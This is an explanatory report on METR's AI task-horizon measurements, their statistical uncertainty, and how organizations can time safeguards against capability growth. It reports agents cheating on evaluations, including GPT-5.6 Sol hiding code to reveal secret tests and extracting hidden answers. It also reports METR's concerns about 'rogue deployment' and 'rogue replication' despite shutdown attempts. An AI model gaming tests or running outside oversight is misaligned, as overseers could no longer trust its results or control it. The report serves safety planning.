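# Using Task-Horizon Trends to Time AI Safeguards Inside Organizations

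## What a task horizon measures and what lead time means

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools on a computer to work through a job in many steps without a person approving each one. Its task horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025 under the name "time horizon". The horizon of the best agents has grown exponentially since 2019, and people try to plan by it because that growth has been regular.

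Suppose an organization uses AI agents to write code. While the agents can manage only ten-minute jobs, someone can look over each result before anyone uses it. Once they can complete a day's work unattended, a quick look is no longer enough, and the organization may want systematic review of their work, tighter limits on their permissions, or stronger security. A safeguard is any measure like these that limits harm from AI agents, and its threshold is the level of capability at which it has to be in place. Safeguards take time to build, so the organization has to start before its agents reach the threshold, and it needs a rough estimate of when that will happen. The task-horizon trend can provide one if the people using it understand what a task horizon measures.

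### How METR obtains a horizon

METR starts from a task suite, a fixed set of test tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the first suite, which has 170 tasks: 97 software tasks from the HCAST collection, which take people between one minute and 30 hours; seven eight-hour machine-learning research problems from another collection, RE-Bench; and 66 single-step items of 30 seconds or less. At the short end, a task that takes a person three seconds is to pick out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another after working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster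 by writing custom code for a graphics processor. A program scores every task.

METR then times humans on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The human times for the first suite are based on more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the durations of its successful attempts. A single slow attempt raises the geometric mean less than it raises the ordinary average. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. When a task has no reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate, as Kwa and colleagues did for 21 tasks. In the suite METR introduced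 in January 2026, 29% of tasks have estimated times (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its measurements, describes how the agent attempts the same tasks. Staff connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and keeps it working in a loop, and adjust the setup on a small, separate set of tasks. They then launch six independent runs per task (Kwa and colleagues used about eight). Each run counts as a success or a failure, and for tasks with a graded score, METR sets the cut-off at human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent got its score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, and re-score them.

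What METR has at this point is a long table of human times and successes. For each agent it fits a logistic curve to that table, which Nguyen and Fithian write in this form:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the agent succeeds and $t$ is the time the task takes a human. The left side is the logit of $p$, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. With $t$ in minutes, $a$ is the agent's log-odds on a one-minute task, and $b$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR's fit gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that many variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

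The horizon is the value of $t$ that solves the equation for a chosen $p$. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is $2^{a/b}$. At 80% the odds are four to one and their logarithm is 1.39, so the horizon is $2^{(a-1.39)/b}$.

For example, METR's report on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gives horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. These two lengths determine the whole curve. They differ by a factor of about 5.5, or 2.45 doublings, and the log-odds drop by 1.39 between them, so $b$ is about 0.57 and $a$ about 4.0. The curve then gives GPT-5 a success rate of roughly 94% on five-minute tasks, 66% on one-hour tasks and 27% on eight-hour tasks. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%, both before and after the 50% mark,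 so success does not drop suddenly at the horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across the models they tested, but the doubling time for the best models' horizons was nearly the same at both success rates (204 and 207 days). Requiring a higher success rate therefore delays the date when agents reach a given task length but barely changes the pace of growth. A factor of five is about 2.3 doublings, so on this trend the best agents' 80% horizon reaches eight hours about 2.3 doubling times after their 50% horizon does. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the original results, used the gap to explain why models that beat experts on many tests were still of limited help in daily work. The best models could complete some tasks that take experts hours, but were reliable only on tasks of up to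 a few minutes.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result substantially. Extrapolating the formula would give GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute.

### Common misreadings

The chart of horizons against release dates is now famous well beyond the people who run such tests. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) described company chiefs who had radically changed strategy because AI might one day replace entire departments. But the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace, and its tasks come only from programming and AI research. METR addresses the most common misunderstandings on its measurements page.

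A task horizon measures difficulty, although many readers take it for the length of time an agent can keep running because its unit is hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish a person's full day of work in a few hours. Similarly, running all night does not show that an agent has an eight-hour horizon. By METR's definition, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could be divided among a thousand people. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

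A horizon is also specific to a kind of work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. Even within software, a horizon depends on who was timed. METR timed people who had never seen the project before, so two hours on this scale means two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, but someone who knows the code may need far less.

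The 50% describes a mixture of tasks more than the agent's reliability on any one of them, and the third mistake is to read it as even odds on every task near the horizon. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, the region around its horizon. The agent succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An organization whose two-hour jobs resemble the tasks GPT-5 always solved therefore has a dependable agent for those jobs, despite the 50% figure. If its jobs resemble the tasks GPT-5 never solved, trying again will not help.

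### The trend and the versions behind it

METR estimates one horizon per model, then finds the trend by plotting the horizons against the models' release dates and fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth comes from the data and is not built into the method. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, across models from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a 50% horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, which had one of 110 minutes.

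By the end of 2025 the best models were running out of tasks they could fail. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, though it had measured human times for only five of those. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* sets the doubling times from the two suites side by side:

| Models released | Doubling time, 170-task suite | Doubling time, 228-task suite |
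|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not run the models from before 2023 on the larger suite, so the top right figure borrows their older estimates. The 196 days also take in models that came out after the first measurements, hence the small difference from 207.)

Both columns show faster growth in recent years than over the whole period, and the new tasks made recent growth look steeper still. Estimates for early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 although the model had not changed. METR attributed this mainly to the changed tasks and to random variation between runs. A horizon is therefore hard to use without the name of its suite. For example, GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes comes from the smaller suite, so comparing it with the 320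 minutes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored on the larger one would overstate the newer model's lead.

The larger suite also soon became inadequate for measuring new models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that Claude Opus 4.6 measured about 12 hours, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 measured about five. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

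METR responded on November 20, 2026, with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than any in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Most human times in the new suite are estimates. The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons, because *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times change it far less.

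The chart also has gaps. METR takes at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and it does not measure every model. After the May update, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 had no measured horizon. The agent an organization is using may be newer and more capable than the latest model on the chart.

### Lead time and the other terms

Lead time is the time from today until the best agents, or the organization's own, are expected to reach the threshold. Build time is how long the safeguard takes to put in place after the organization decides on it. If lead time is longer, the difference is slack. If build time is longer, the organization is already late when it decides, and it will have to either hold its agents back until the safeguard is ready or run them without it.

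The lead time is the number of doublings left before the threshold, multiplied by the doubling time. Suppose the threshold is four times today's horizon, which is two doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the lead time is about seven months. If it doubles every seven months, as in the original trend, the lead time is fourteen months. A safeguard that takes ten months to build would be ready with four months to spare on the slower trend, but about three months late on the faster one.

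A safety framework is an AI company's published policy linking thresholds to safeguards. The thresholds need not be task lengths. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic counts this threshold as met when it observes or expects AI capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and automation of that research is a plausible cause. Comparing such a threshold with a task horizon requires a further argument about how long a task an agent must handle before it speeds up research that much.

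Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before release. It matters for lead times because METR dates each model by its public announcement. If a developer's staff start using a model two months before it is announced, the developer has two months less to prepare safeguards than the public trend line suggests.

Some forecasts use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead of a task horizon. The ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that they combine tests because most benchmarks saturate too quickly to track progress for long, and because bad and extremely bad models both score zero. Their statistical method places the tests on one long scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on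 software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Nguyen and Fithian note that the index can draw on many more tests than METR's suite because it is not tied to an outside unit such as human time, but that this also makes it harder to interpret. A manager can picture a task that takes a week, but cannot tell from a score of 166 which jobs now need a second person to check the work.

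## Choosing the task length at which a safeguard becomes necessary

To get a date from the trend, an organization has to decide which safeguard it is timing and what harm that safeguard should prevent. A threshold in hours suits harms that become possible only when an agent can complete a long task on its own. Other harms can follow from a single good answer to a question. The length of task an agent can complete matters little for those harms, so a date from the trend would mislead.

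### Which harms depend on task length

| Harm | Safeguard | Is task length a good guide? | Success rate that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents working unattended do damage that nobody notices | Review of their work, limits on their permissions | Yes for review, less so for permissions | High |
| Agents automate AI research, and progress outruns a developer's precautions | Security against theft of the model, oversight across the company | Partly: research needs long tasks, but also judgment | High |
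| Attackers use agents to break into computer systems | Limits on who can use the model and for what | Yes, if the horizon comes from cyber tasks | Low where attackers can retry |
| A model gives advice that helps someone make a biological weapon | Filters on requests and answers | No | None: other tests apply |

Most organizations are dealing with agents that work unattended. The longer the job, the more an agent does before a person looks, and the more that person then has to read. Task length is therefore a good guide to when systematic review has to replace casual checking. It is less useful for setting permissions. An agent that is allowed to delete a database can do so in the first minute of a ten-minute job, so an organization may need to restrict that permission whatever its agents' horizon. Researchers have also estimated horizons for work that models do without writing out their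 reasoning, which matters for safeguards that depend on reading that reasoning.

A short task horizon is fairly good evidence that automated AI research is still some way off, because an agent that cannot finish long tasks cannot do it, but a long horizon is weak evidence that it has arrived, because an agent that finishes long tasks may still fall short in other ways. When Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, some said that the model, with a little help, sometimes finished a week of an entry-level researcher's work in under a day. Respondents also found that it lacked "taste" and struggled to revise a plan when new information came in. The safeguards for automated research are also slow to build. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs automated research with projects to protect the company's models from the world's best-resourced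 attackers, and with central logs of all critical AI development that AI systems search for signs of trouble.

Task length matters for cyberattacks because breaking into a network takes many steps, but a horizon measured on general programming tasks is a poor substitute for one measured on attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates a separate cyber horizon. Its tasks require an agent to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to keep results comparable over time. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% cyber horizon of 16 minutes.

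AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the doubling time. The November 2025 estimate was eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. The February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, counting from late 2024, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. With the newer estimate, the lead time for a threshold two doublings away fell from sixteen months to a little over nine. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did far better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

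AISI was also running out of hard tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Attackers have no reason to keep to such a limit, so dates projected from this trend are likely to be too late. An organization that sets its cyber threshold above about 12 hours cannot use this suite to tell when agents are getting close.

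Biological advice is different because a person does the work and the model supplies what that person does not know. A few correct answers could be enough to make a safeguard necessary, even if the model can finish only short tasks alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) sets the threshold at a model that can significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. It compares what they could do in up to a year with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* likewise uses hours only for cyber, and for biology relies on knowledge tests and on how well non-experts do in the lab.

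Those tests may not settle how large the risk is. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic put its safeguards in place as a precaution. For this harm, an organization does better to act once it can no longer rule out the danger than to wait for a date. Task length may matter more if the danger is an agent that designs a new weapon from start to finish, because that work takes experts a long time.

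### Thresholds published in hours

Anthropic's October 2024 policy also contains a threshold in hours. A model reaches it if it can complete, without help, a wide range of advanced software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic called this a checkpoint because it comes well before dangers such as automated AI research or models that earn money and use it to run copies of themselves. If a model fell short of the checkpoint, Anthropic could conclude that it was also below the threshold for automated research, without testing for that separately.

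Anthropic tied the checkpoint to the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It aimed to meet the standard, or come close, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. It also promised to publish a progress update around then, specify in more detail the safeguards for the automated research threshold, and start testing for that threshold directly.

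This was weaker than the first version of the policy, from 2023, in which similar abilities automatically triggered the higher standard. Anthropic no longer believed that those abilities, at the level it first considered, required that standard. A critic in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong discussion, found the downgrade unsettling and objected that Anthropic had not explained it. Anthropic stated its new belief in the changelog but did not give the evidence for it.

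Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that March, kept the checkpoint. It also split the threshold for automated research in two and set out the safeguards for each part. Anthropic left the checkpoint unchanged in the next revision, in May.

The checkpoint was awkward to test for. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, two tests with different pass marks, and the model scored below the checkpoint on one and above it on the other. On the first, it had to solve on average more than half of 42 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and it solved 16.6. On the second, it had to write an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file in only 20% of attempts, and it succeeded in 15 of 46. The mixed result did not delay the security standard, because Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month, mainly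 because of chemical and biological weapons.

Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 of 45 such bugs on average, just short of the 22.5 it needed and about the same as Opus 4.5. Yet METR's 50% horizon had more than doubled between those two models, from about five hours to about 12. The bug test was probably a poor match for the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint, since it includes any problem that takes more than an hour. The policy also refers to an expert's hours, but Anthropic described the test using those of an entry-level engineer at the company. That engineer would presumably need longer for the same task, so two to eight hours of their work corresponds to easier tasks.

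Another of its tests shows how much a model's result can depend on the scaffold, the software around the model. The task is to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up represents about eight hours of human effort, or a workday, and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours, or a workweek. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold, just under the one-day level, and 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, past the one-week level.

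Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because it could see models approaching a threshold but couldn't tell whether they had passed it. The July 2026 version defines automated research by whether models could replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and the definition includes no task length. But Anthropic notes there that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

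By early 2026, the best models had passed the whole two-to-eight-hour range at a 50% success rate. It is less clear whether they had passed it at higher success rates, as the calculation below shows.

METR has used time horizons mainly to explain why it was not yet worried. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, it judged that models a step beyond GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous either by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or through "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and keep themselves running despite attempts to shut them down. In its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR expected OpenAI's models to stay below a 50% horizon of 20 hours for the next six months unless the trend broke, and it considered even 20 hours too short for a catastrophe by either route.

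METR's reasons were mostly about reliability. At that level, an agent would still fail at least half the time on tasks longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about four times shorter. People who check all of an agent's code cannot get a tenfold speed-up if reading and correcting it takes more than a tenth of the time it would have taken to write. Rogue replication would require agents to run complex operations while police and fraud investigators look for them. METR had also seen agents do worse in messy settings than on its tasks. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

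The best models have since passed 20 hours, as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week. This does not show that they have become dangerous in METR's sense, because METR considered 20 hours too short for that. But a lesser danger had already appeared. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR judged it plausible that agents in use inside leading AI companies had both the ability and a motive to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any person knowing. The best public models that spring measured between about 12 hours and the 16 hours at which METR's suite became unreliable, although the internal models METR examined may have been stronger. A company that used 20 hours as its threshold for monitoring its own agents could well have started too late.

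### Which success rate to use

A threshold of eight hours is incomplete without a success rate. The gap between an agent's horizons at low and high rates is larger than most people would guess. In terms of the logistic curve from the previous section, the horizon at success rate $p$ is

$$t_p = t_{50} \times 2^{-\operatorname{logit}(p)/b}$$

where $t_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $b$ is the slope, about 0.565 for GPT-5. At 10% the logit is −2.20. Dividing by the slope gives 3.9 doublings, or a factor of about 15, so GPT-5's 10% horizon is 15 times 2 hours 17 minutes, which is about 34 hours. At 95% the logit is 2.94, or 5.2 doublings in the other direction, and the horizon is about four minutes.

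| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Doublings from the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 hours | 3.9 longer |
| 20% | 12.5 hours | 2.5 longer |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 0 |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 2.5 shorter |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 5.2 shorter |

Each doubling in the right-hand column also takes time. If the slope stays the same and horizons double every 3.6 months, the best agents' 10% horizon reaches any given length about 14 months before their 50% horizon does, and their 95% horizon reaches it almost 19 months after. The gap between the 10% and 95% horizons is then nearly three years, or more than five if horizons double every seven months, so the choice of success rate can easily matter more than the choice of trend.

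Whether current models have passed Anthropic's old checkpoint also depends on the success rate required. If an agent had a 50% horizon of 40 hours and its success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours, near the top of the checkpoint's two-to-eight-hour range. Its 95% horizon would be a little over one hour, below the range.

A low success rate is the right threshold when a single success does the harm and the attacker loses little by failing. Anthropic's cyber evaluations similarly count a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic argued that even moderate success rates could matter for attacks on web applications, because attackers can test locally and lose little when an attempt fails. For attacks that exploit insecure software on a remote server, it thought consistent success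 was probably the minimum needed, because real systems resist repeated intrusion.

Unattended work calls for a high success rate, because people stop checking an agent when it is nearly always right. Suppose a team gives its agents 50 jobs a week and stops reading the results once 95% of them are good. Two or three bad results a week then go unread, so the team needs another safeguard by then. The rate to use is the one at which people actually stop checking, which an organization can find by looking at how often its staff open the agents' work before accepting it. If staff stop checking at 80%, the safeguard has to be ready about ten months earlier on the 3.6-month trend.

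### Why the tails are weakly supported

These calculations extrapolate the curve to task lengths for which METR has little data. GPT-5's 34 hours is longer than any task in the suite used to estimate it. According to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), most of the tasks behind the original horizons take people eight hours or less, so the 10% figure extends a slope fitted mainly to shorter work.

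The 10% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in the 80% horizon. METR's November report gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 26 minutes instead of 25, which lowers the 10% horizon from 34 hours to 32. The uncertainty is much larger than a minute. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 95% confidence interval runs from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes for the 50% horizon, a factor of nearly five, and from 9 minutes to 80 minutes for the 80% horizon, a factor of nearly nine.

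METR did try that model on two tasks that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game built to a specification. Counting attempts by an early version, the model failed all five attempts at each task. At 20 hours the model's curve gives a success rate of about 16%, so ten attempts should have produced one or two successes. But ten failures would happen about one time in six even if the curve were right and every attempt independent, so the result leaves the tail of the curve about as uncertain as before.

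Faulty tasks and doubtful scores can distort a horizon set at a high success rate. A 95% horizon allows only one failure in twenty, so a few failures that are not the agent's fault can change it a great deal. When METR reviewed failed runs, it found problems with seven of the 170 tasks (about 4%). Leaving them out raised the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. If faulty tasks were as common among short tasks, they would account for most of the failures that a 95% success rate allows. METR also re-scored 14 successful runs as failures because the agent had cheated. These were about 4% of the runs it checked, and re-scoring them lowered the 50% horizon by roughly an hour.

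The slope may not hold for newer models either. AISI found that its longest cyber tasks were too short to determine how sharply the reliability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 falls as tasks get longer. An organization that wants a threshold at 10% or 95% reliability would do better to measure the 50% or 80% horizon, where the evidence is stronger, and use it to estimate a wide range for the 10% or 95% horizon.

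### Why retries help less than independence implies

If attempts were independent, an attacker's chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance of success on each attempt. Thirty attempts at 2.3% each would then give even odds. On GPT-5's curve, a 2.3% success rate corresponds to tasks of about 230 hours. An attacker who could try thirty times would therefore have even odds on a task of nearly six working weeks, using a model that usually fails at a day's work.

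Retries help less than the formula predicts because the formula treats $p$, an average over tasks, as the agent's chance of success on every task of a given length. Retrying helps a lot on tasks where the agent's actual chance is middling, and hardly at all on tasks it always or never solves.

Near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks and never solved another third, so retrying helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. In that case, five attempts would give a 97% chance of solving any of these tasks. With the actual mixture, five attempts would raise the average success rate to about two thirds at most, unless some of the tasks GPT-5 never solved have a small chance of success that a handful of runs did not reveal.

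In its November report, METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matches the best real agent on each task. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the problematic tasks. METR considers this estimate biased well upward because the method picks the luckiest agent on each task after seeing the results. The suite's lack of long tasks may lower the estimate, but it is still far below 230 hours.

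Raising the token limit can help a model solve a task when more attempts do not. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt within the token limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. So for an organization deciding when to restrict access to a model, a user's token budget may matter as much as the number of attempts.

Some attacks do fall in the middle, where repeated attempts help. AISI also tests agents on undefended simulated company networks, with the attacker already inside. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in six of ten attempts and a harder one in three of ten. At a success rate of three in ten, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 83% of the time. An organization worried about a specific attack can learn more from running it repeatedly in a copy of its own network than from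 reading a low success rate off a curve fitted to other tasks.

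## Checking how reliable the measured trend is

To estimate when agents will reach its chosen threshold, an organization needs to know the horizon of today's best agents and the doubling time. Researchers know the doubling time much better. A published horizon is uncertain by a factor of two or more in either direction, while most corrections to the data barely change the long-run doubling time. People who accept the same measurements still disagree about whether the growth will continue.

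### Errors in the current horizon

METR publishes each horizon with a 95% confidence interval. To calculate it, METR draws tasks at random from its suite, with repeats allowed, draws attempts at those tasks in the same way, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval mainly reflects which tasks happen to be in the suite. For most models it has extended about a factor of two each way, but for Claude Opus 4.5 on the smaller suite it ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, around an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. Thomas Kwa wrote in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) that the true figure could be three and a half hours or six and a half.

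The intervals widen as a suite saturates, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of its tasks. Estimating the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50% requires tasks that the agent often fails, and the January 2026 suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower end, while the upper end is nearly seven times the estimate. The suite has plenty of tasks that a weaker agent would fail, but hardly any that could distinguish a strong agent from a much stronger one.

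Less than two weeks later, METR lowered the estimate to about 12 hours because it had found a mistake in its curve-fitting. Alexander Barry explains the mistake in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026). The fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, and a shallower curve falls from that high success rate to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

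The corrected interval for Opus 4.6 was still 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally but thought the underlying results were more informative. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. An organization could conclude that the model could do some day-long tasks, even though nobody knew whether its horizon was six hours or 60.

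METR's interval also leaves out several kinds of error. Barry estimated the effects of the choice of tasks, the shape of the curve and random errors in human times. ErnestScribbler estimated the effects of failed human attempts and of an error shared by all the human times.

| Source of error | Effect on 50% horizons | In METR's interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two either way | Yes |
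| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | No |
| Random errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | No |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | 28% to 47% higher once they count | No |
| Human times all too long or all too short | A factor of 2.3 either way | No |

Human times are least certain for the longest tasks, because METR estimated most of those times rather than measuring them. Barry compared estimates with actual timings on tasks that had both, and found that about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Even if errors this large are random, they don't cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high. This makes the best models appear to complete longer tasks than they do.

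Barry tried to correct for this by adding artificial errors to the human times, recording how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero error. For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. It is very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. In a cruder test, Barry treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, so a few wildly overestimated tasks cannot explain why those horizons are so long.

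METR calculates human times from successful attempts only, so someone who gives up after six hours does not affect the result, even though the failure suggests that the task takes longer than that. Kwa explains that METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Counting them would raise horizons by about as much as Barry's correction would lower them. An organization therefore has little reason to adjust METR's estimate up or down, though the estimate could be off by a factor of two or more.

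The shape of the curve matters because agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the whole fitted curve. Barry tested this effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although its record had improved.

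Other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, or one doubling, so an organization with a threshold based on the 80% horizon should allow for agents being closer to it than METR's figure suggests. Kwa also warns that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate, since METR's formula has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. Barry found that a curve with the same slope for every model most accurately predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

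With so few long tasks, a handful can change a model's horizon substantially. METR has published 34 of its tasks, including all five RE-Bench tasks in the current suite, and Barry checked whether models do better on those. Excluding them barely changed most models' 50% horizons, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 is also strong on other optimization problems, and Barry suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

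### Cheating and the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

The widest range so far came from a scoring decision. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

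METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, even though both come from the same model on the same tasks. Counting the attempts as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

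The lowest figure is the most relevant to an organization that wants to know how much useful work an agent can do unattended, since a result that only appears to pass the tests is a failure for whoever relies on it. It is less reassuring to an organization worried about agents getting around restrictions, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment takes skill. METR notes that cheating rates can also depend on the prompts and the wording of the task, so a different setup might have produced a different range.

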